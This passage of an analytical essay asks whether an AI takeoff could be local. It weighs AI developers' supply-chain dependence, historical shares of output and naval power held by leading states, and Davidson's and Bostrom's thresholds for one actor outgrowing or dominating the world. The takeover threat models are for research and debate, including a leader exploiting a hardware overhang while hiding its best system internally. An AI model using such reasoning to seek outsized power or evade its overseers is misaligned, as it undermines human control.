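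Developments since then support each of them on a different point. The leading developers sell general-purpose models, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But knowledge now moves easily between AI systems through open-weight models and training on rivals' outputs. xAI trained its programming model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude for months, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). After Anthropic cut off xAI's access, xAI's engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary.

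In the comments on his post, Hanson also distinguished automation from self-sufficiency, since different groups could each automate one stage of production and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary computers did their own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors. But phones and laptops now send most of their AI requests to data centres full of specialised chips.

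### Cost, alternatives and time

An outsider could measure dependence by the share of an actor's costs that it pays to others, by the number of suppliers it could switch to, or by how long it could keep working if a supply stopped.

Cost share is the easiest measure to calculate. Anthropic's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 imply operating costs of about $10.6 billion, including $5.6 billion for compute. Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute, so at least half of its costs went to other companies.

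This share measures exposure to prices. Akimitsu writes the relationship as

∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

where C is the cost of making one unit of a product, p is the price of an input, and θ is the input's share of C. In words, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. If compute had cost Anthropic 10% more that quarter, its costs would have risen by about 5.3%, or $560 million, which is more than half of its operating profit.

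An input's share of costs can badly understate the harm from losing it. Chips need gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of their cost, say 0.01%. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, a chip would cost only 0.09% more to make. Gallium would look thousands of times less important than compute if judged by cost share, but a manufacturer that couldn't get any and had no substitute couldn't make the chip.

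A company can also buy a smaller share of its inputs from others without becoming much more independent. Google designs its own AI chips and owns its data centres, so it pays less to other chip designers and cloud companies, but it still needs manufacturers and memory suppliers that its rivals also use.

Counting alternative suppliers is more informative about stoppages, but the count has to include suppliers further up the supply chain. Anthropic lists compute agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, Fluidstack and SpaceX, and it runs Claude on three families of chips. But one company does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, so the three families probably share a supplier at that step. Also, the 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom only start to arrive in 2027, so they couldn't replace a supply that stopped in 2026.

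The third measure, how long output could continue, takes both stocks and alternatives into account:

months of output = stock / (monthly use − monthly supply from elsewhere)

Suppose a chip factory uses 100 kg of gallium a month, has 300 kg in stock, and can get 40 kg a month from a second supplier. If its main supplier stops, it can run normally for 300 / (100 − 40) = 5 months. If it learns to use 30% less gallium per chip, it can run for 300 / (70 − 40) = 10 months. If the second supplier could also provide 70 kg a month, the factory would never run out.

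The stoppage harms the factory only if its stock runs out before a replacement arrives, so an analyst should compare how long the stock will last with how long a replacement will take. Replacement can take years. Akimitsu reports that a new mine typically takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, and that a new US power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. Gallium might be quicker to replace because it is a by-product. Existing flows of aluminium and zinc ore contain enough gallium to supply five times current production, but refiners would first have to install equipment to recover it.

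Companies can shorten the wait for power by building their own plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would serve data centres directly. A data centre with its own gas plant depends less on the local utility but needs a steady supply of gas.

The same calculation works for money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, so at that rate the money would have lasted about 22 months if every customer had stopped paying. It might run out sooner, because Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute over the coming years. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise.

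### Bottlenecks further up the chain

Markets become much more concentrated further up the supply chain. Akimitsu's HHI scores for model usage and cloud computing were both below 1,500. The table gives the scores for some inputs to AI chips.

| Input | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
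| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. If the largest has a 57% share, a score of 4,174 implies that the other two have about 22% and 21%. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does 90% of advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into a working chip. Packaging's score of 8,100 is TSMC's share squared, and the companies that do the other 10% could add at most 100 points. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

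These scores describe a weakness all AI developers share. If TSMC's packaging lines stopped, every leading developer would soon run short of new chips, and their ranking might not change. The bottlenecks matter more for Hanson's question of whether one actor could outweigh the rest of the world, because a leader would have to replace these companies or secure their cooperation to keep adding chips. A supplier could also help create a local takeoff by selling to only one developer.

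Governments can use the same bottlenecks. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Taiwan has 92% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, which makes its factories another target for pressure.

A higher HHI doesn't mean that a stoppage would cut production sooner. Lithography has the highest score in the table, but the machines last for years. If ASML stopped selling them, chip factories could keep using the ones they had for as long as they could maintain them. Memory's score is less than half as high, but every new AI chip needs memory, so a stoppage would cut production as soon as stocks ran out.

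### A map that counts relationships

Cen and colleagues also calculated concentration for their November 2026 map of about 9,700 organisations, with very different results. For companies linked by compute and hardware, the HHI is 0.054, where 1 is a monopoly. That is 540 on the scale used above, about the same as a market of 18 equally sized companies.

The score is low because it measures each company's share of reported relationships. If one month's documents describe Nvidia supplying Meta, that counts as one relationship in the map, whether the order was worth $10 million or $10 billion. It counts again if the next month's documents mention it. A sole supplier with three customers can therefore have a much smaller share than a company that announces a new partnership every week. Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

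The number of relationships a company has can be a poor measure of how much others depend on it. Cen and colleagues sorted companies into clusters whose members deal mostly with one another, then counted each company's links to other clusters. In compute and hardware, Nvidia had 165 such links and TSMC had 27, although Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its AI chips.

The direction of the links is more useful. Cen and colleagues used it to score how far upstream each organisation is, and TSMC ranked furthest upstream. The map can also help an analyst find suppliers with a stake in their customers. ASML, for example, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in 2025 and received about 11% of the company.

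### Anthropic and Colossus 1

A developer may depend on a direct competitor for computing power. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre to train Grok, a rival to Claude. SpaceX later rented the site to Anthropic, giving it more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Anthropic had been rationing access to Claude before then, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

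SpaceX had spare capacity because it struggled to use Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that mismatched chips and delays in sending data between sites made it hard to connect Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres. SpaceX had already moved Grok's training to Colossus 2. Its AI division, xAI, owned the chips but was not self-sufficient, because it was also short of researchers. 虎嗅网 reports that xAI's pretraining team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year.

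Measured by spending, Anthropic depends heavily on its rival SpaceX for compute. The rent, $1.25 billion a month, was probably more than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's computing capacity, since compute rented at short notice costs more. SpaceX also accounts for only about a tenth of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how quickly Anthropic has added other suppliers.

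Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX runs until May 2029 and could be worth up to $84.5 billion, but Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has called the arrangement short-term and said the company might take the capacity back. If it did, Anthropic would have to find other chips or serve fewer customers.

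Evicting Anthropic would also cost SpaceX $15 billion a year until it found another tenant or a more profitable use for the chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX earns more than half of its revenue from renting compute to the two companies. Google's contract is worth $920 million a month, so Anthropic provides about 58% of their combined rent when both pay in full.

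The rental therefore has opposite effects on locality. It lets Anthropic grow faster than it could with its other suppliers alone, but it gives a competitor $15 billion a year that it could spend on its own AI. Hanson described the second effect when he wrote that suppliers share in a winner's gains.

### Could a takeoff finish before the inputs ran out?

Needing new chips may not restrain a leader at first, because it can run better software on the chips it already has. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in a comment on "Total Nano Domination". He thought there was a hardware overhang, meaning computing capacity that people had built but didn't yet know how to use well. An AI that found much better algorithms could use this capacity without ordering new chips from TSMC.

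How fast the actor's software improves determines whether losing others' inputs would affect it soon enough to matter. An actor with 15% of the world's running AI compute and no software advantage would have to become about 5.7 times as efficient as everyone else, or two and a half doublings, to match their effective compute. The table considers two cases, in which on the first day either the actor's data-centre owner gives it 90 days' notice or its customers stop paying and leave it with 22 months of cash.

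| The actor's software advantage doubles every | Time to match everyone else | Would the notice expire first? | Would the cash run out first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 2.5 months | no | no |
| six months | 15 months | yes | no |
| year | 30 months | yes | yes |

In the fastest case, the actor overtakes everyone else before either limit applies. In slower cases, suppliers have time to act if they know what is happening, but a developer that uses its best system only internally may give them little warning.

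Some inputs would still matter in the fastest case. Chips need constant electricity, and the owner of a data centre can switch them off immediately, even if the contract forbids it. If the number of chips stayed fixed, experiments could become the bottleneck, and the advantage might stop doubling long before it reached 5.7.

The size of today's overhang is uncertain. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a slow run-up could leave no overhang, and Anthropic's rationing suggests that its own chips had little idle time. But busy chips may still be running inefficient software. Colossus 1 was a small overhang of a different kind, because Anthropic quickly found a use for chips that xAI had struggled to use.

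A leader that had exhausted the gains from software would again need new chips, and therefore TSMC, ASML and the memory makers. By then, it might be able to pay far more than anyone else or design chips that avoid some of the bottlenecks. It would still have to wait for somebody to build the factories, unless it could speed up construction.

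## What shares did leading powers hold in the past?

By some counts, Britain and the United States have each had a navy as large as all others combined, but neither has ever had an economy as large as the rest of the world's. Britain produced nearly a tenth of the world's output and almost a quarter of its manufactured goods in the nineteenth century, and the United States produced more than a quarter of world output in 1950.

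### Output, factories and warships

The output shares below come from the economic historian Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, which estimates what each country produced in selected years, in dollars adjusted for price differences. Paul Bairoch, also an economic historian, made the best-known estimates of manufacturing, which appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. The naval shares come from a 1988 study by the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson, quoted in Mandle's *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited* (2025).

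| Quantity | Leading power | High point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Britain | 9.1% in 1870 | Maddison |
| World output | United States | 27.3% in 1950 | Maddison |
| World manufacturing | Britain | 22.9% in 1880 | Macmillan |
| World manufacturing | United States | about 50% soon after 1945 | Mandle |
| Naval power | Britain | 66% in 1816 | Mandle |
| Naval power | United States | 71.8% in 1949 | Mandle |

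### Why the estimates differ

The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE* puts the peak US share of output at 22%. That is Maddison's figure for 1973, so the series may leave out 1950, when the share was higher. Maddison's table may also miss the true peak, because it has no entry between 1913 and 1950. The US share was probably higher in 1945 than in 1950, because war had wrecked the other industrial economies. The 50% figure covers only manufacturing, and Mandle takes it from the journalist Fareed Zakaria, not from Bairoch.

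Britain never made a majority of the world's manufactures. Mandle writes that it made 53.2% at its height, citing Bairoch at second hand, but that figure was probably copied from the wrong row of a table. The Macmillan table gives 53.2% as the share of Europe as a whole in 1860, and 19.9% as Britain's.

Naval shares depend on which ships are counted. Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, explain how Modelski and Thompson changed their measure as ships changed. For the years up to 1654, they counted state-owned, ocean-going armed sailing ships. After that they counted only ships with enough guns to fight in the main line of battle, at least 30 in 1655 and 60 a century later. From 1816 they combined ship counts with naval spending, and from 1946 they counted heavy aircraft carriers, later adding nuclear submarines and the warheads they carried.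 Mandle describes the US shares of 61.3% in 1945 and 71.8% in 1949 as shares of tonnage, but the measure changed in 1946, so some of the apparent rise may only reflect the switch to carriers.

Counting only the biggest ships also leaves out much of the fleet. Frigates, sloops and other light vessels made up 43% of the Royal Navy's tonnage by the end of the Napoleonic Wars (O'Brien and Duran 2010, *Total Factor Productivity for the Royal Navy*). Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017), in *Sea Power*, include smaller ships and find that the British navy was about as strong as the next two combined for much of the period from 1700 to 1850. Britain could have matched the next two with well under half of the world's ships. If they had 20% and 15%, for example, Britain would have had 35%.

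The same problem affects estimates for today's US Navy. Koyama and colleagues give it almost 35% of the world's naval power. But Acquisition Talk's *Does the US still have 50% of major warships* (2021) reports that the naval analyst Robert Rubel put the US share at about 50%, counting major warships able to operate far from shore. Whether the United States has as many warships as everyone else combined therefore depends on how many small ships the analyst includes.

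### Britain's eightfold rise

Davidson claims in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and uses this to guess how far the share of a country that led in AI might rise. A footnote puts Britain's share at 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900. Maddison's table has similar figures, with 1.1% in 1500, 9.1% in 1870 and 8.3% in 1913.

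The factor of eight is therefore sound, but most of those four centuries came before the industrial revolution. Britain's share of world output had already grown 2.5 times by 1700, before steam engines or factories mattered. It grew 1.8 times between 1700 and 1820 and 1.7 times between 1820 and 1870. Even if we credit industry with all the growth after 1700, it only tripled Britain's share.

The starting figure is also the least certain, because nobody measured national output in 1500. If Britain's true share that year was 1.5%, it rose sixfold by 1870. Manufacturing fits the claim better, because Britain's share of it grew tenfold, from 1.9% in 1750 to 19.9% in 1860.

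### How quickly the leaders rose

The next table compares how long the leader in each rise took to double the ratio of its size to everyone else's. Hanson's definition of a local explosion requires this ratio to exceed one.

| Leader and quantity | Change in share | Growth in ratio to everyone else | Average time to double the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, output, 1500–1870 | 1.1% to 9.1% | 8.7 times | 120 years |
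| Britain, manufacturing, 1750–1880 | 1.9% to 22.9% | 15 times | 33 years |
| United States, output, 1820–1950 | 1.8% to 27.3% | 20 times | 30 years |
| United States, manufacturing, 1800–1900 | 0.8% to 23.6% | 38 times | 19 years |
| United States, naval power, 1915–1945 | 12% to 61.3% | 12 times | 8 to 9 years |

The last row is approximate because it joins two data sets. The 12% is a share of tonnage, while the 61.3% comes from Modelski and Thompson's index. Still, the US Navy's share clearly rose much faster than that of any of the economies. A government can order warships far faster than its economy can grow, and US rivals also lost many ships in the war.

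AI chips resemble warships in this respect, because a company with enough money can buy or rent them quickly. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to everyone else's grew by a factor of 1.55 in 2025, a rate that would double it every 19 months. That is about five times as fast as the US Navy's rise, although the figure covers only one year and OpenAI started with a share of about 6%.

A leader can also lose share while it is still improving. Britain's share of manufacturing fell from 22.9% in 1880 to 18.5% in 1900, and a table from Fordham University puts its share of world industrial production in 1913 at 14.0%, behind Germany's 17.7%. Yet Britain's industrial output per person was still growing. On Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head, reprinted by Macmillan, where Britain's level in 1900 is 100, Britain rose from 87 in 1880 to 115 in 1913, while Germany rose from 25 to 85 and the United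 States from 38 to 126.

### Could the leaders turn their shares into control?

Rasler and Thompson call a state a "world power" if it has at least half of the world's long-range naval capability. Since 1494, only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have met this test.

Portugal is the closest precedent for a tiny actor that dominates one key task. According to Maddison's estimates, it produced about 0.26% of world output in 1500. Mandle reports that it had 112 warships in 1512, more than any rival. Portugal dominated partly because China had disbanded its much larger fleet after 1419.

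Hanson's definition requires an actor to outweigh the rest of the world economy, and Portugal's superiority at sea never made it that large. Its ships took over valuable sea routes but couldn't take over the much larger economies at either end. Portugal's share of world output was still about 0.26% in 1600, and by then the king of Spain ruled the country.

Britain used its navy to seize colonies, protect its trade and force China to open its ports. China had produced 33% of world output in 1820 and Britain only 5%, but a large share of output gave a country little protection without a modern navy.

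But Britain's advantage was much smaller on land. Koyama and colleagues argue that the larger side has a bigger advantage at sea than on land, because ships on open water have nowhere to hide. Military power on land is therefore spread more widely, and today the largest army has only about 11% of the world's soldiers. Macmillan's *Taking Measure* combines military personnel and spending with energy use and iron and steel production to estimate how well each leading state could fight a war. On this index, Britain's share was as low as 26.5% between 1816 and 1830, although it had 66% of naval power in 1816.

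New technology later weakened Britain's position at sea. Koyama and colleagues point out that warships changed little during the age of sail, so rivals had few chances to overtake the leader. Steam engines and iron armour made old fleets obsolete, including Britain's, and gave other countries a reason to compete again. Britain responded by promising to match the next two navies combined, which seems only to have encouraged its rivals to build more.

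O'Brien and Duran think the Royal Navy was probably only slightly more efficient than its competitors before 1805, and that it won mainly because Britain spent more on it. A lead of that kind lasts only as long as the leader can outspend its rivals. Rasler and Thompson also argue that leading economies decline because other countries copy their inventions, their original industries run out of easy improvements, and established firms resist replacing those industries.

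The United States had a better chance of dominating the world in 1945 than Britain ever had, but it used much of its strength to rebuild other countries. It paid for European recovery through the Marshall Plan, helped Japan, and set up institutions that gave its allies a voice. Mandle notes that American dominance in manufacturing lasted only through the 1950s. American policy caused some of that decline, and a leader that wanted to keep its share could have chosen differently.

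### Leads measured in time

The United States had 100% of the world's nuclear weapons for 49 months, from the first atomic bomb test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That is a larger share than any in the tables above. Yet in 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than a share of 100% suggests. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, probably too few to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Few Americans wanted another war. Soviet spies inside the American bomb project helped shorten the lead. With a larger arsenal and a more ruthless government, the 49-month monopoly might have ended differently.

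Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the nuclear race with five others. The second country trailed the first by about three years for the hydrogen bomb, five years for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, and one to four months for satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles. Bostrom notes that these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff, which he thinks would last days at most, and shorter than a slow one, which would last decades. A developer with a typical lead could therefore complete a fast takeoff before its nearest rival had begun, but during most of a slow takeoff that rival would be in takeoff too.

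All six races were between superpowers that spied on each other and spent enormous sums to keep up. Companies might catch up faster, because they hire each other's staff and sell their products to the public. They might also give up sooner if they ran out of money.

### Why first movers may gain less each time

In *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted perhaps four occasions when something began to grow much faster than before: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Early adopters gained each time, but he thought they gained less with each transition. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next one, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

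Hanson's first reason is that each doubling of the economy now takes fewer generations. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. At 25 years per generation, a doubling took 10,000 generations for hunters and 36 for farmers, and takes less than one for industry.

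Suppose the first group to find a better way of life keeps its advantage for a tenth of the time the economy takes to double, and grows 1% faster per generation than its neighbours. Among hunters, the advantage lasts 1,000 generations, and the group grows about 21,000-fold relative to its neighbours. Among farmers, it lasts fewer than four generations, and the group gains about 4%. In an industrial economy, the gain is too small to notice.

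Hanson acknowledges that this reason depends on how long a generation lasts, which AI could change. He expects the next economy to double in a week to a month. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, a monthly doubling contains only a third of a generation, and the historical trend continues. If an AI could usefully redesign itself every day, a monthly doubling would contain about 30 generations, almost as many as in the farming era.

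Second, people have become better at copying one another. An animal with a better brain could pass it on only to its descendants, so the improvement spread by displacing other animals. A factory owner could copy a competitor by visiting it, hiring its engineers or buying its machines, so good ideas could spread without their inventors replacing everyone else.

The third reason is growing interdependence. A group that relies on its neighbours can't easily leave them behind, because its growth depends on theirs. Hanson thinks the industrial revolution needed an economy the size of western Europe, a point he repeats in *Britain Was Too Small* on Overcoming Bias. Britain started the revolution but, in his view, gained little on the rest of western Europe, while the region as a whole gained more on the rest of the world.

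Maddison's figures support this only from about 1820. Between 1820 and 1913, Britain's output grew by a factor of 1.2 relative to the rest of western Europe's, and western Europe's grew by a factor of 1.6 relative to the rest of the world's. But between 1700 and 1870, the factors were 2.5 and 1.7. Britain pulled well ahead of its neighbours at first, and they later regained some ground.

Hanson's trend also rests on only four cases. Nobody can measure how much the first animals with brains gained over their competitors, and one exception would be enough to break the pattern.

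### Could AI be harder to copy?

A reader replied to Hanson's post that farming and industrial methods are easy to copy because outsiders can see them at work, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell only the results. Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum strengthens this objection. He expects that companies would train a few machine minds intensely, copy the best ones cheaply, and use strong security to prevent bootleg copies. One company could then give a new skill to a million workers in a day while its competitors got nothing, which is the reverse of Hanson's second trend.

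Secrets have been hard to keep so far. Davidson argues that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Competitors can also buy a robot or a phone and take it apart.

In the comments on Davidson's post, one reader argues that leaks will mostly stop once AI does the research, because no human employees will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to join the team. The reader also thinks copying would be too slow. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, people elsewhere would need months to take apart its latest product, which would be obsolete before they finished. Davidson replies that the followers would have AI too, so they could copy faster. He agrees that spying would decline, but thinks companies spread more knowledge by selling and publishing than they lose to spies.

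The two end up agreeing that much depends on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson accepts that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lag could leave followers too far behind to copy the leader in time. They might still catch up if software progress then slowed while factories and robots took years to build. Secrecy also doesn't weaken Hanson's third reason, because a company that hides its model perfectly still has to buy chips from others.

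### From countries to companies

A country's share of output is split among many actors. Thousands of British mills competed with one another in 1870, and nobody could direct them all towards one goal. A navy has a single chain of command, so its share is a better comparison for a company's share of chips. Davidson expects a company to be better than a country at refusing trades that help its rivals, because its managers can forbid sales that a country's competing firms would rush to make.

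Companies are much easier to stop than states. Britain and the United States had their own territory, courts and armed forces, and only another state could seriously threaten them. An AI company operates under a government that can tax it, break it up or seize its data centres. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, yet the British government took over its territories in 1858.

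The slow pace of past rises may also be weak evidence that a company's share must grow slowly. Britain couldn't copy its skilled workers, and it needed decades to build railways and train engineers. An AI company can copy a trained model in minutes, and Anthropic added more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity within a month by renting a rival's data centre. Portugal's experience is more relevant to what happens after a company's rise, because a company that led the world in AI research would still need factories, energy and raw materials that other people own.

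## How large a share would count as local?

People who write about AI disagree widely about the share that matters. Davidson looks for a majority of the world economy, Kokotajlo thinks 30% of the relevant research might be enough, and Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage without specifying a share. They disagree partly because they are answering different questions. An actor might need one share to outgrow everybody else, another to defeat them and another to stay ahead permanently. No country has ever produced half of the world's output, but Portugal dominated important sea routes while producing about 0.25% of it.

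### More than the rest combined

Hanson's definition requires the leader's capacity A to exceed everyone else's combined capacity R, so the leader's share must be above one half. This threshold assumes that the others would act together and that their capacities add up.

Students of war have long made the first assumption. *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 2010) quotes Quincy Wright's 1942 description of a system that convinces every state that aggression would meet "an invincible combination of the others". But the leader has to beat all the others together only if they all join the coalition. If a fraction c of their capacity joins, the leader needs A > cR, which means a share above c / (1 + c). That is 50% if everyone joins, 33% if half do and 20% if a quarter do. Rival AI companies might pool their chips against a runaway leader, or a government might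 force them to. The rivals might also notice too late, or each hope to strike a separate deal.

Dollars of output can be added across actors, and chips roughly can too, but research often can't because several laboratories can make the same discovery. Suppose a leader makes 40 discoveries a year and six rivals make 10 each, so the leader has 40% of the total. If the rivals work in secret and their 60 discoveries include only 35 different ones, the leader has found more than all of them combined.

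### Davidson's growth argument

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate the world economically without attacking anyone. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work people do, and robots that take over physical work. A country could then spend its output on more labor, which would produce more output to spend on labor, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

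He illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and pulls away.

Suppose two economies produce 60% and 40% of the world's output, and neither trades with the other or copies its technology. With k = 1 and output measured in units of the starting world total, the larger economy produces 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 at t = 1.5, and the smaller one produces 0.4 / (1 − 0.6) = 1. The larger economy then has 6/7 of the total, or about 86%.

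| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.65 | 60.00 | 1.18 | 98% |

If the leader starts out growing by 3% a year, one unit of time is 20 years. Its share then takes 30 years to rise from 60% to 86%, and only three more to reach 98%. In year 30 the leader is growing by 30% a year and its rival by 5%. The equation gives infinite output a few years later, so some physical limit has to stop the growth before then.

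Davidson also explains the effect as a fixed lead in time. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path and eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

### Why trade raises the threshold

Without trade, the largest economy would eventually outproduce all the others combined, even if it started with well below half of world output. Suppose a leader has 25% of world output and five other countries have 15% each. If nobody trades, the leader matches the other five combined at t = 3.3, and its share keeps growing after that. But if the five trade freely and grow as a single economy with 75% of output, the leader's share falls to 10% by t = 1.

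A country can therefore be sure of outgrowing any combination of the others only if it starts with more than half. This 50% is a starting share, unlike the 50% in Hanson's definition, which is the share the leader ends up with. Davidson doubts that a country with 25% could increase its share by bargaining with the others one at a time. Its share would shrink towards zero if it refused to trade, so it couldn't credibly threaten to refuse.

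The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, or one-third as much as everyone else combined. Davidson suggests that leading in AI might multiply this ratio by eight, as he thinks industry did for Britain. The United States would then produce about 72% of the world's output. The same multiple would give China two-thirds if it led instead. If the multiple were only three, closer to Britain's rise after 1700, the United States would have half and China 43%.

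An alliance could qualify much sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5% of world output. They reached that level without any AI takeoff, so holding a majority when a takeoff starts doesn't by itself make the takeoff local.

### Could a majority go it alone?

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States were cut off from ASML, it would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The United States would keep its majority of world output, and if its output later doubled every year or even every week, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that still let it outgrow the others.

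Davidson therefore doesn't find this objection convincing, but his example assumes that both sides lose equally. Suppose a leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output. If the leader lost two-thirds of its output and the rest of the world lost only a third, the leader would fall behind, with 20 units against about 27.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, and the leader's own companies would compete to sell it to them. AGI would supply plenty of mental work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would still be outside the United States. In his example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to make robots with German machines, and those robots build the next generation in Germany. A single American supplier of AI might take most of the profit, but if several competed, the German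 companies might keep it.

To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make the country richer in the short run. Davidson thinks that might take a very large and well-coordinated effort. He thinks an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips is the most likely to attempt this, though a small group that had seized power might also try.

A majority also has to stay united. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could prevent such splits, and a government could stop part of its country from breaking away.

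Even a country that had outgrown the rest of the world might lose its lead once technology stopped improving and other countries caught up. Davidson argues that it could keep its lead by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy could make its share permanent. But a country with 60% of output might get only 60% of the new resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

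### Could one company do it?

In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. AI would eventually do nearly all cognitive labor, so the monopoly would give the company almost 100% of it. But production also needs machines, buildings and other physical capital. Davidson puts the rest of the world's stock of this capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build its own capital before the monopoly ended.

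Davidson generously assumes that the company has $1 trillion of capital and nine months. If its robots and factories double every month, it would end up with $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, more than everyone else's $400 trillion. But his own estimate for the period just after AGI is a doubling time of about a year. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and it would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing.

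The company needs its majority by the time the monopoly ends. Davidson explained in a reply to a reader that if the others have more capital when they get equally good AI, they will build more in the next round, learn more from building it, and grow faster from then on. He added that a company with much smarter AI might learn more from each machine, which would weaken the argument.

Davidson has since become somewhat less sceptical. He now thinks the relevant doubling time is the one the company could achieve once AI has used up the quick gains from improving its own software and is far more capable than the first AGI. In the scenario he finds most plausible, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital, and robots whose number doubles in about a month at first and then faster. The company would need nearly 11 doublings to pass $400 trillion, so if it had only those six months,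 each doubling would have to take 17 days on average. Davidson would still bet against this happening. The government would also have strong security reasons to intervene.

### Decisive strategic advantage

An actor with much less than half of the world's output might still be able to take over. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by what its holder could do, so the share it requires depends on the method used to take over. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, that a project gains the advantage when its capability is far enough ahead of other projects'. She adds that even an AI more capable than all of humanity might not give anyone this advantage, because its copies could work for many different owners.

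In a sceptical reply included in Grace's post, Christiano wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This would raise its output to $10 trillion, or about 9% of the total if everyone else produced $100 trillion. Christiano acknowledged that his figure would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, so even his demanding standard was well below half, which would take a 100,000-fold increase.

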